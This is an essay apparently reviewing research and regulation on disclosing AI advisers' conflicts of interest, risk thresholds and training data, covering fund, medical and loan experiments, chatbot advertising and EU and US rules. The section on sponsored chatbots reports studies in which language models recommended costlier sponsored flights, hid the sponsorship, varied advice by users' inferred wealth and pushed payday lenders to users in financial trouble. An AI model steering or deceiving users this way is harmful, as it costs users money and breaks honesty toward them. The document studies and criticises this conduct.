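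The first fund leaves (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 units of a 50-unit payment before any growth, and the second leaves 42.7. They leave 89.2 and 91.2 units of a 100-unit payment. The first fund is therefore better for payments of up to 66 units and the second for larger ones, however the index moves. The better choice doesn't depend on an investor's risk preference, so the researchers could say for certain who had chosen badly.

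Most investors could consult an adviser before choosing a fund. For two groups, the adviser was a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, instructed to promote a randomly selected fund. Some investors therefore heard arguments for the better fund and others for the worse one. When the researchers asked the model neutrally, it identified the better fund 99% of the time.

One group learned nothing about these instructions. The researchers presented the chatbot to another group as the bank's and disclosed that a participant playing the bank would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. They did not say how large the bonus was or which fund earned it. Two other groups chatted with people who earned a commission, and received the same kind of disclosure. Without any advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund.

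| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Disclosing the bank's interest had no detectable effect. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the groups with and without the disclosure differed by 0.8 percentage points (standard error 4). The disclosure might therefore have protected as many as 9 investors in 100, but even then most of the 29-point loss would remain.

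However, the bank group differed from the other chatbot group both in learning about the bonus and in believing that a bank had provided the chatbot. If a bank's name increases trust and a bonus reduces it, the two effects could cancel out.

The disclosure was also vague. An investor could only guess that the chatbot was promoting the fund that paid the bonus. She never learned that it would have recommended the same fund however much she was investing, and that its recommendation therefore contained no information about which fund suited her. The experiment is good evidence that a general notice about interests does little, but it did not test a notice that states the adviser's instructions.

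An investor who knew how the chatbot worked would have ignored its recommendation and checked its arithmetic. Few seem to have questioned it much, since investors most often sent only one message. Someone equally likely to get either version would have chosen correctly about 61% of the time with the first chatbot and 63% with the bank's, compared with 64% alone. The chatbot's persuasiveness therefore didn't help, on average, a user who couldn't tell which version she had.

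Being good at the task did little to protect people from bad advice. Among investors whose large payments made the second fund better, 88% chose it without advice, but only about 48% chose it after a chatbot promoted the other fund. These investors also scored higher on financial literacy. But some of them may have been right only because they looked for the lower management fee, a habit that happens to work for large payments. It is easier to argue someone out of a habit like this than out of an understanding of the fees.

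Ordinary participants who earned a commission swayed investors less than the chatbots did. Professional advisers came closer to matching the chatbots, but only 200 investors talked to a professional. Every human adviser's commission was disclosed, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure weakens human advice either.

Greubel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2026) in which persuasive chatbots led more people to choose sponsored products. Explicitly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce that effect.

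### Labelling advertisements

Disclosure also fails when people don't notice it. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a ChatGPT-based chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers. It inferred each user's interests, demographics and personality from the conversation, matched the conversation to a topic, and promoted one of ten products on that topic, chosen at random. The 179 participants used a version with no advertisements, with unlabelled advertisements, or with advertisements disclosed in the corner of the screen.

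With the disclosure, 29 of 59 participants (49%) still noticed no advertisements. With so few participants, the true share could plausibly be between 36% and 62%. Participants generally noticed that the chatbot mentioned products but did not necessarily think of this as advertising. Very few clicked on the disclosure.

Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements, even though the products were picked at random. When the advertisements were labelled, participants found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Disclosure changed people's opinions of the adviser, which is a weaker result than changing their choices. Greubel and colleagues measured choices and found no change. They told investors about the bonus directly, so the investors are less likely to have overlooked the disclosure.

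Some of the evidence that the advertisements affected decisions comes from participants' own reports. In an article that The Media Online republished from The Conversation, two of the researchers write that many participants said the chatbot had influenced their decisions, and some said they had "outsourced" their decision-making to it. These reports probably miss the most important cases, because people who didn't recognise an advertisement can't report that it influenced them.

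Several participants asked the chatbot about its advertisements instead of clicking on the disclosure. This is natural in a conversation, and it suggests that a chatbot should be able to answer such questions. But the model would be describing itself, and users could not check the answer from within the chat.

### Naming the source

The simplest disclosure is whether an AI or a person wrote the advice. For *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. One in ten participants received a bonus of 50 pence per point reported, so people had a reason to lie. Honest reports would have averaged 3.5.

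Some participants first read a short text, written by either another person or GPT-J (an early open language model), that encouraged them to report a high number. Reports averaged 3.98 without advice and 4.59 after dishonest advice from the AI, or 4.61 when the researchers disclosed that an AI had written it. Dishonest advice from people had almost the same effect, and advice to be honest had no effect.

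The label gave participants new information. Those without it knew only that the author was equally likely to be a person or an AI, and they guessed which it was no better than chance. Given the margin of error, the label could have lowered reports by at most about 0.24, while the advice had raised them by 0.61.

But advice about a die roll is unusual because the participant already knows the result and the advice gives her no new evidence to weigh. It may give her an excuse to lie, and an excuse from an AI may work as well as one from a person. The experiment therefore suggests that an "AI" label won't stop people from following tempting advice, but it provides little evidence about how a doctor would weigh a diagnosis labelled as coming from an AI.

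A label did matter in a field experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to predict whether borrowers would repay personal loans. They showed its risk ratings to 27 of the bank's advisers, who then gave their own ratings and recommendations. Customers visiting two branches saw ten loans, decided which to invest in, received advice and decided again. The analysis covers 130 of these customers.

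For four of the loans, the AI alone and a banker working with the AI gave identical advice. Customers who believed the advice came from the AI alone followed it 68.3% of the time, compared with 79.2% for those who believed a banker had worked with the AI. The banker's involvement was a poor reason to trust the advice more, because it had not detectably changed the accuracy of the recommendations. The AI's advice and the joint advice were each correct for seven of the ten loans that customers saw.

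A follow-up online experiment suggested that people felt more emotional trust when a banker was involved, but found no evidence that they expected better advice. This would explain why a third group of customers, who heard only about the banker, followed the joint advice about as often as those who heard about both the banker and the AI.

The third group's label left out an information source, so those customers did not know that the banker had seen an AI's risk rating. If one of them had asked the same AI about the same loan, she might have mistaken its agreement for an independent second opinion. A doctor could make the same mistake if she asks a colleague for his view without knowing that he has already consulted the hospital's AI system.

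A chatbot was more persuasive than people in the fund experiment, whereas advice at the savings bank became more persuasive once a person was involved. This is probably because of what the advisers wrote. The bank's customers saw a brief recommendation and a risk rating, and on the four loans only the description of the source differed. The chatbot in the fund experiment wrote its own arguments, and a language model that wasn't told their origin rated them as more persuasive than the human advisers' arguments. An AI's writing may therefore increase its influence by more than its label reduces it.

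### Explaining the recommendation

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of explaining AI advice. They gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 written cases each, with five possible diagnoses per case. The students divided 100 percentage points among the diagnoses, saw a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o and divided the points again. The recommendations were right 73.4% of the time. About half of the students also saw the AI's reasons, such as the symptoms that pointed to appendicitis.

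The table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis after seeing the advice:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| With explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |

Explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper gives them as 6.3 and 4.9 percentage points in its table, 6.0 and 4.4 in its text, and 4.3 and 4.6 in its abstract. If the effects didn't depend on how often the AI was right, explanations would do more harm than good when the AI's accuracy was below 44% (using the table's figures) or 52% (using the abstract's). At the AI's actual accuracy of 73.4%, explanations helped overall.

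Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each student's change of mind. Suppose that a student gives a diagnosis a probability of p and the AI then recommends it. If the AI is right with probability μ and its errors are spread evenly over the other four diagnoses, the new probability should be:

pμ / (pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4)

With p at 10% and the AI's accuracy, μ, at 73%, the student should move to 55%. When the AI was right and explained itself, students changed their minds as if μ were 88%, which would take this student to 77%. When it was right but gave no explanation, they responded as if μ were 84%, which would take her to 70%. Averaged over right and wrong recommendations, the implied accuracy was about 86% with explanations and 82% without them, so roughly two thirds of the overrating was not due to explanations.

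The calculation assumes that the AI's evidence is independent of the student's. Both were diagnosing the same case, so they may well have relied on the same symptoms and made mistakes on the same patients. If so, the students should have changed their minds less than the formula allows, and they overrated the AI by even more. But a good explanation can remind a student of something she had forgotten, which would justify more confidence than the AI's general accuracy does.

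Explanations barely helped students tell good advice from bad, though they should have if they worked that way. The implied accuracy was 8.1 points higher for right recommendations than for wrong ones without explanations, and 9.0 points higher with them. The explanations mainly made all the advice more convincing.

Wrong AI advice did the most harm to students who had been right at first. Before seeing the recommendation, these students assigned the correct diagnosis an average probability of about 80%. Afterwards, they assigned it 36% if they saw only the recommendation and 21% if they also saw an explanation.

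Khanna and colleagues recommend showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is high enough. This would help if confident recommendations are more often right, which someone would have to check for that AI. A doctor would also benefit from knowing the 73.4% accuracy figure. An explanation gives her reasons to believe one recommendation, but she needs the accuracy to estimate how often such reasons will lead to a wrong answer.

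### Recognising an adviser's aims

An adviser's explanation can also reveal what it cares about, or appears to care about. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people choose advisers for their aims or for their recommendations. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them three chatbots' replies to eight everyday dilemmas.

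In the paper's example, a parent who puts family first is deciding whether to accept a promotion. One chatbot advises declining it because being with the children matters most. Another also advises declining it, but so that the parent stays free for a bigger offer. A third advises accepting it because the money will help care for the children.

Participants most often wanted to consult the chatbot that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. It received 40% of their choices, 8.3 percentage points more than the chatbot that matched both their values and their decision, and 10.1 points more than the one that matched only their decision. When participants considered using the same chatbots for new tasks, their preference shifted towards the one that matched both. Twelve percent of participants wanted none of the chatbots for a consultation, compared with 38% when the chatbot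 would act on their behalf.

These results suggest that people care about an adviser's aims as well as its recommendation, but there are other explanations. The researchers used the questionnaire to infer which decision each person's values favoured, so some participants may have agreed with the "opposite" recommendation. Others may have wanted to hear the best case against their own view. The participants also had nothing at stake, because the dilemmas were other people's.

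In this experiment, each chatbot's stated reasons reliably reflected its values because the researchers designed them to. An ordinary model's stated reasons may not be what produced its recommendation. If people choose advisers whose reasons sound like their own, a vendor could attract them by changing the reasons without changing the recommendations.

People may also misread an adviser's attitude as a sign of its ability. Danwitz, Dvorak and colleagues (2025) gave participants advice from algorithms in a task where they could either explore, by trying less familiar options to learn about them, or exploit, by sticking with what had worked best. Exploring resembles risk-taking because it often sacrifices some immediate reward. Participants were more likely to follow the algorithms that exploited, even though they benefited from the exploring algorithm's advice. They did not prefer algorithms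 that matched their own tendency to explore.

Danwitz and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken consistency for competence. A doctor could easily make the same mistake with a language model that gives the same recommendation ten times in a row.

Neither experiment directly addresses risk preference. Park and colleagues studied values, and Greubel and colleagues designed their funds so that risk preference wouldn't matter. To test whether people can correct for an adviser's attitude to risk, researchers would have to tell participants what that attitude is and see whether their decisions change in the right direction.

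Suppose that doctors who treat only when the chance of infection is at least 70% all receive the recommendation "treat". Some learn that the adviser's threshold is 20%, others that it is 50%, and the rest learn nothing about it. With calibrated, evenly spread probabilities, as in the earlier example, "treat" implies an average probability of 60% for the first group and 75% for the second. Doctors who correct for the threshold would therefore treat only in the second group. If the first two groups treated equally often, disclosing the threshold would not have helped them, even if it was accurate.

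The savings-bank experiment came close to such a test. Yang and colleagues set their AI to recommend a loan whenever its expected payoff was higher than that of not investing, a risk-neutral rule. For example, a €100 loan that pays back €130 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing returns €104 on average, so the AI would recommend it. A customer whose utility is the square root of her money should turn it down, because its expected utility is about 9.1 (0.8 × √130), while keeping the €100 gives her 10 (√100).

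The main analysis would count that customer as not following the advice, even though she used it well. The advice also came with a rating of the risk of default, which she could have compared with her own limit. One could measure how far people can adapt risk-neutral advice to their own risk preferences by checking whether cautious customers turned down the riskier loans that the AI recommended and bolder customers accepted them.

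### Telling the adviser one's own preferences

A user could instead ask the adviser to adopt her risk preference, but first she has to communicate it. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared two ways of doing this. They asked 267 American adults to choose between the lotteries in 13 pairs and then to write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 used each person's earlier choices to predict their choices in 13 new pairs, and another copy used the written instructions.

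| What the AI knew about the person | Choices predicted correctly | Out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 8.5 |
| Written instructions | 71% | 9.2 |
| 13 earlier choices | 74% | 9.6 |

Choices had a statistically clear but small advantage over instructions, less than half a question out of 13, and both helped only modestly. The AI probably used most of the information in the choices, since a standard economic model fitted to them did about equally well, at 75%. Some of the remaining errors may come from people who hardly care which of two similar lotteries they get.

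Collecting choices also takes little effort. Two choices worked as well as the written instructions if they came from the harder questions or from those designed to reveal inconsistent preferences. Two choices from easy questions, where almost everyone picks the same lottery, raised the rate only from 65% to 68%.

The instructions were weak mainly because of how people wrote them. When Claude described each person's preferences based on that person's choices, another copy of Claude that saw only the description predicted 73% of the new choices. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's own averaged 239. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as people did. Descriptions by GPT-5.4 did no better than people's own, so the benefit depends on the model.

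People whose choices departed from expected utility theory had the most difficulty conveying their preferences. For example, many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so someone who maximised expected utility would not switch from the safer option to the riskier one. Each additional pattern of this kind lowered the success rate by 4.1 percentage points when the AI used the person's instructions and by 2.6 points when it used their choices.

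An AI that predicts such choices better shouldn't necessarily copy them. Someone who switches between the two pairs might want to change one of her answers once she sees that the pairs are related. An adviser that had learned from her choices would repeat the switch on her behalf, so one that followed a considered instruction might serve her better.

Participants decided whether the AI should use their choices or their instructions. Among those for whom one was more accurate, 56% picked it, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Giving the AI both doesn't solve this problem, because the two sometimes pointed to different lotteries. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time.

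An investor could still combine parts of both methods. She could make a few difficult choices between realistic outcomes, ask the adviser to describe the preference they imply, and correct that description before using it. She would then have a written statement that reflects both her choices and her own review. Ellis and Huang did not test this combination, and their lotteries were far simpler than decisions about a pension or a course of treatment.

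### Small stakes and single sessions

Participants in these experiments had little to lose from following bad advice:

| Experiment | People who received advice or wrote instructions | What depended on a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Greubel and colleagues | 2,000 online participants | Less than 10 pence, on average |
| Leib and colleagues | About 1,600 online participants | 50 pence a point, for one person in ten |
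| Khanna and colleagues | 257 medical students | A small part of about 108 yuan, and a donation |
| Yang and colleagues | 130 bank customers | A €100 investment, with a small chance that it counted |
| Ellis and Huang | 267 online participants | One lottery, drawn at random |

The first figure follows from the rules of the fund experiment. The index grew by 18% per period on average. For someone who invested 100 units each time, the worse fund cost 2 units per payment, or about 22 units in total after growth. At 400 units to the pound, that is less than 6 pence. The highest average cost, for someone who made the smallest allowed payments, was still only about 9 pence.

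An investor who sensed that little was at stake had no strong reason to check the chatbot's arguments. She might even have followed its recommendation out of kindness, since she knew a real participant could earn a bonus, and this would hide any distrust the disclosure created. But investors did not know which fund paid the bonus or how much it was, so kindness is unlikely to explain the whole result.

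The experiments could also understate the problem because the stakes were low. The fees changed the final value of the fund by about 2% for someone who invested 50 or 100 units each time. On a pension of £100,000, that would be £2,000, which would give a seller much more reason to promote the worse fund, and perhaps to do so more skilfully. It is unknown whether buyers would become more careful to the same degree.

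The savings-bank experiment is the most realistic in other respects. It used the bank's own customers and advisers, and real loans from a lending platform. But Yang and colleagues supplied the €100 for each loan, so nobody risked their own savings. They promised to pay at least a tenth of the customers, each for one of their twenty decisions. Each decision was therefore guaranteed only a 1 in 200 chance of affecting what the customer earned.

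The main comparison was also small, with 45 customers who had advice from the AI alone and 42 who had the joint advice. For the four loans with identical advice, the 11-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, even if every decision is treated as independent. The experiment makes it more credible that a familiar human source makes people more willing to follow advice outside the laboratory. It can't confirm that disclosing a conflict of interest would fail at a real bank, because the bankers' bonuses rewarded accurate recommendations, which left no conflict to disclose.

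The bank's customers finished in about 17 minutes, and the investors in the fund experiment typically took 14, but someone who uses the same adviser for months might learn from its mistakes. A doctor whose adviser often says "treat" before a test comes back negative has reason to suspect that it has a low threshold for treatment or overestimates the risk. An investor in the worse fund has less to learn from, because her savings may grow well in either fund and her statement shows only the one she chose.

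## What deployed systems disclose to their users

In the fund experiment, the researchers decided what investors would learn about the chatbot. Users of a real product depend on what its provider publishes, what outsiders can test and what the law requires. These differ among general chatbots, hospital software and automated investment advice.

### Chatbots instructed to favour a sponsor

A company that offers a chatbot usually gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues from Princeton and the University of Washington tested what happens when those instructions favour a sponsor. They had 23 models play a booking assistant for a website that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour these airlines but didn't order it to. The user wanted a flight,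 and the model had two to choose from. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor, but many models still brought up the sponsored flight. A language model judged whether they revealed the sponsorship.

| Model | Recommended the costlier sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship after bringing up the flight unasked |
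|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Of these five models, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight least often but was the most likely to hide the sponsorship. A model can therefore give fairly good advice on price and still leave users unaware of the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stopovers, so checking those details would not have revealed the sponsor.

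In a third experiment, the user was in serious financial trouble. The system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. That condition gave the models a good reason not to mention the lenders. Nine of the ten models in the results still recommended them at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

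The results also varied with the user's apparent income, which the models could infer from details such as occupation. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of well-off users and 48.6% of poorer ones. The figures for individual models are less reliable; for example, the paper gives Gemini 3 Pro's rate for poorer users as 27% in one place and 0% in another.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they varied the commission and the user's wealth separately. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by no more than 5 percentage points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate from 10–15% to about 90%. The model evidently responded more to the user's wealth than to the website's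 commission. The schedules were comparable, so a rich traveller got nothing extra for the money she spent. If she mentioned her job in passing, she would have no way of knowing that it had changed the advice.

This second study reproduced the main result. The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time, and two Qwen models released in 2026 did so 73% and 81% of the time. The concealment rates are much less certain because they depend on which model judges the replies. GPT-4o, which Wu and colleagues also used, classified 33% of 1,000 replies as hiding the sponsorship, but an open-weight judge classified 5% of the same replies that way.

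### What the user can do about it

Maier and colleagues also tried adding to the user's message a one-sentence instruction to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models.

The paper's title credits the table, but the sentence also included a rule for choosing. Giving the rule without the table worked almost as well, with a rate of 2.4% for the open-weight models. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser, without giving it a rule, only reduced the rate to 20.1%. The user's precise statement of her objective probably helped most, because it left no room for the sponsor's.

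This is easy when the user wants a low price and the prompt includes every price. But a patient can't reduce her goals for a treatment to "the cheapest acceptable one", and no wording will help a traveller if the website leaves the cheaper flight off the list.

Both studies show how models respond to instructions to favour a sponsor, but the researchers wrote those instructions. To judge a real product, we need to know whether its provider gives it such instructions.

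### What chatbot makers say about advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. By the end of August, annualised ad revenue had reached $1 billion and ads were available in over 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

OpenAI's central promise in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) is that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." The company also promises to label ads, separate them visually from answers and keep conversations private from advertisers. It chooses ads by matching them to the conversation and, depending on the user's settings, to past chats.

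OpenAI's engineers say that a language model called the "orchestrator" summarises the conversation and retrieves possible ads. It assesses whether an ad would be useful to the user before assessing its value to the advertiser. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* reports that this model runs separately from the one that writes the answers. If so, ChatGPT differs from the booking assistant in the experiments, where the model that gave the advice also had information about the sponsor.

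But this is OpenAI's own account. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites the objection that users can't check whether OpenAI has adjusted answers to favour a product, because they can't see the training data or the fine-tuning. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, a user can open a panel that explains why she saw an ad. The panel doesn't explain the answer above the ad.

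Outsiders could test part of the promise. Free users can turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages, so researchers could ask the same questions from free accounts with and without ads and compare the share of answers that recommend an advertiser's product. If ads raised this share from 20% to 25%, the researchers would need about 560 answers from each kind of account for the difference to be twice its standard error. A university or regulator could collect that many, but an ordinary user could not. The test would also miss any favouritism that training had built into the model for all users. To look for that, researchers would have to compare answers from before and after a company began advertising.

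Ads in ChatGPT have become harder to distinguish visually from its answers. The first ads had a shaded box, and AdExchanger's *So Begins ChatGPT's Endless Ad Iterations; YouTube Affiliates With AliExpress* reports that they have since lost the shading, the prominent "Sponsored" wording and finally the box. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default* reports that since October 30, 2026, OpenAI's system has also rewritten ads to suit the conversation unless the advertiser opts out. Ryan Liu, one of the researchers behind the flight experiments, told Yashee in an interview that regulators will find it hard to oversee ads that are different each time. Even clear labels may not be enough, because "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce persuasion in an experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta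 Ribeiro, 2026).

OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that people can talk to after clicking an ad. These are much closer to the booking assistant, because the business paying for the agent has an interest in what the user decides. A user can't tell from OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's own answers how such an agent weighs her interests against the sponsor's.

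Ads are not supposed to appear near conversations about health, mental health or politics. OpenAI enforces this with models that must distinguish, for example, someone describing their own mental illness from someone learning about mental illness in general. A patient asking about an infection should therefore see no ads if the models classify her question correctly.

Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its chatbot Claude free of ads (AdExchanger, *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*). A chatbot without ads has one fewer conflict of interest, but its users still don't know how it weighs a missed infection against a needless treatment.

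### Training-data summaries and a single answer

AI companies disclose little about their training data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere compile, scores them out of 100 for what they publish about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, and training data was among the areas where companies were most secretive. The researchers changed their criteria between the two editions, so the fall doesn't measure only a change in the companies' behaviour.

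Two laws now require AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The EU's AI Act has required them for general-purpose models since August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's template covers public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, data from users and synthetic data. For scraped text, most providers must list the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content they took from each. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to describe their training datasets, including the datasets' sources or owners and when the data were collected.

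Suppose a chatbot recommends a shorter course of antibiotics and the doctor wants to know whether this advice comes from a trial she has already read. The summary may list the journal's domain, but she couldn't tell from this whether the developer scraped that trial, whether the model retained anything from it, or whether it affected this answer. If the domain is missing, the trial may still have been in the data, because the journal could fall outside the top 10% or another website could have described the results.

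The collection dates are more useful. If the developer stopped collecting data in 2024 and the treatment guideline changed in 2025, the model can't have learned the new guideline in training. The doctor should then check whether it looked the guideline up. Dates can rule out a source but can't show that the model used one. The summaries are more useful to people with questions about the whole dataset, such as publishers who want to know whether a company used their work.

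### Clinical decision support

Hospital software has more specific rules. In the United States, a 2024 rule from the federal office for health information technology requires certified record systems to show users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool supplied by the system's developer. These include who funded the tool, what its output means, which patients were in the training data, and how it performed in tests. In December 2025, the office proposed removing this requirement, so a hospital buying a tool should check whether it still applies or require the same disclosures in its contract.

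The other American rule exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the professionals must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on those recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises developers to explain in plain language how the software works and what data it is based on, and to point out missing or unusual information about the patient. The information about the patient would help the doctor judge a particular recommendation, for example by showing her that the system had no blood test. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but it still emphasized that professionals should be able to review the basis for recommendations.

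A developer can also choose not to meet this condition and accept regulation of its software as a medical device instead. If the developer does meet it, the doctor can check the evidence behind a recommendation, but the condition doesn't require the developer to disclose the software's decision threshold.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Providers must supply instructions that allow the organisation using the system to interpret its output. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its training data. For a medical device, they go to the hospital, which might not pass them on to the doctor. An amending law postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply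 from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 13 does not mention decision thresholds. A regulator could reasonably conclude that nobody can interpret a recommendation to "treat" without knowing the threshold, but a provider could argue that accuracy figures are enough.

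Accuracy figures reveal a tool's threshold if they cover two nearby alarm settings. Suppose a developer publishes results for 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them infected, at the tool's usual alarm setting and at a slightly lower one. The lower setting flags 20 more infected patients and 80 more uninfected ones. So about 20% of the patients who only just qualify for an alarm are infected, which is the threshold the doctor needs. Among as many patients at a hospital with half the infection rate, the lower setting would flag about 10 more infected patients and 84 more uninfected ones, so the threshold there would be about 11% at the same alarm setting. Most accuracy tables report only one setting, so the doctor can't do this calculation from them.

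### Explanations for patients and borrowers

Other European rules give rights to people affected by a decision. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, they can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision relied on a high-risk system listed in Annex III and had legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes credit scoring and emergency triage, but an ordinary diagnostic device is high-risk under a different part of the Act, so a patient whose doctor followed such a device's advice would usually have no claim under Article 86.

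Article 86's start date is also less clear than Article 13's. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and its original date was August 2, 2026. But it depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, so people may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already entitles people to an explanation of some automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22). The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the outcome could be enough.

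For a borrower, such an explanation can come close to revealing a threshold. If the company tells her that she would have got the contract with an income €200 a month higher, she knows the income threshold for someone like her. She doesn't learn how the company weighs an unpaid bill against a lost customer, because the threshold also depends on how the company predicts who will pay.

This right covers decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. It normally doesn't cover a decision that a doctor makes herself after considering the advice. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be a covered decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The right might therefore apply in a hospital where doctors almost always follow the software, though the court has not decided such a case.

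### Automated investment advice

Automated investment advisers, often called robo-advisers, ask customers about their finances and attitude to risk and then choose a portfolio. In the EU, a firm that gives investment advice must give the client a report explaining how the advice suits her, including her risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. American advisers must act in the client's interest and disclose conflicts. In 2017, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance encouraging robo-advisers to explain the assumptions and limits of their algorithms.

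These rules come closest to covering risk preference, but they concern the client's attitude to risk rather than the adviser's. Suppose two firms both call a client "moderate", and one puts 50% of her $100,000 in stocks while the other puts in 70%. If stocks fall by 40% and her other investments hold their value, she loses $20,000 with the first firm and $28,000 with the second. Both firms can truthfully report that the portfolio suits a moderate investor. She can at least see the share in stocks, and can judge the adviser's caution better from that than from the label.

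Clients who can see their portfolio may still not know why it looks cautious. In 2022, subsidiaries of Charles Schwab paid $187 million to settle SEC charges over a robo-adviser that kept part of its clients' money in cash. The SEC found that Schwab had presented the cash as the result of a careful investment method, when its own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with lower returns for the same risk. Schwab earned money by lending the cash out. The subsidiaries neither admitted nor denied the findings. Clients could have taken the cash for prudence, and only an investigation with access to internal documents established the firm's interest in holding it.

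These duties were designed for firms in the business of advising investors, but a general chatbot can give very similar advice. Someone who asks ChatGPT how much to put in stocks gets neither a suitability report nor a statement of the method behind the answer.

### A duty to state the threshold

The rules described here leave the following gaps:

| Adviser | Decision threshold | Error-cost ratio | Risk attitude |
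|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Clinical decision support | No express duty, though Article 13 might imply one | No duty | No duty |
| Automated investment advice | No duty | No duty | The client's in the EU report, but not the adviser's own |

The argument for a duty to disclose is strongest for a clinical tool with a fixed alarm setting. Someone has already chosen the setting, and the developer or the hospital can measure its effect, while a doctor would need hundreds of patient records to do so. The doctor could immediately use a statement such as "Of patients who only just trigger this alert, about 20% have an infection." The figure should be the observed infection rate, not the tool's own estimate. An error-cost ratio is less suitable as a requirement, because a developer who picked the setting to limit the number of alarms may never have chosen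 a ratio and would have to invent one.

Trade secrecy is a weak reason for developers to withhold the threshold, because one infection rate wouldn't help a competitor rebuild the model. It is a stronger reason to withhold details of training data, and xAI has sued to block California's AB 2013 partly on these grounds. In the Austrian case, the court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Regulators could handle system prompts in the same way, checking for instructions to favour a sponsor without publishing the rest of the prompt.

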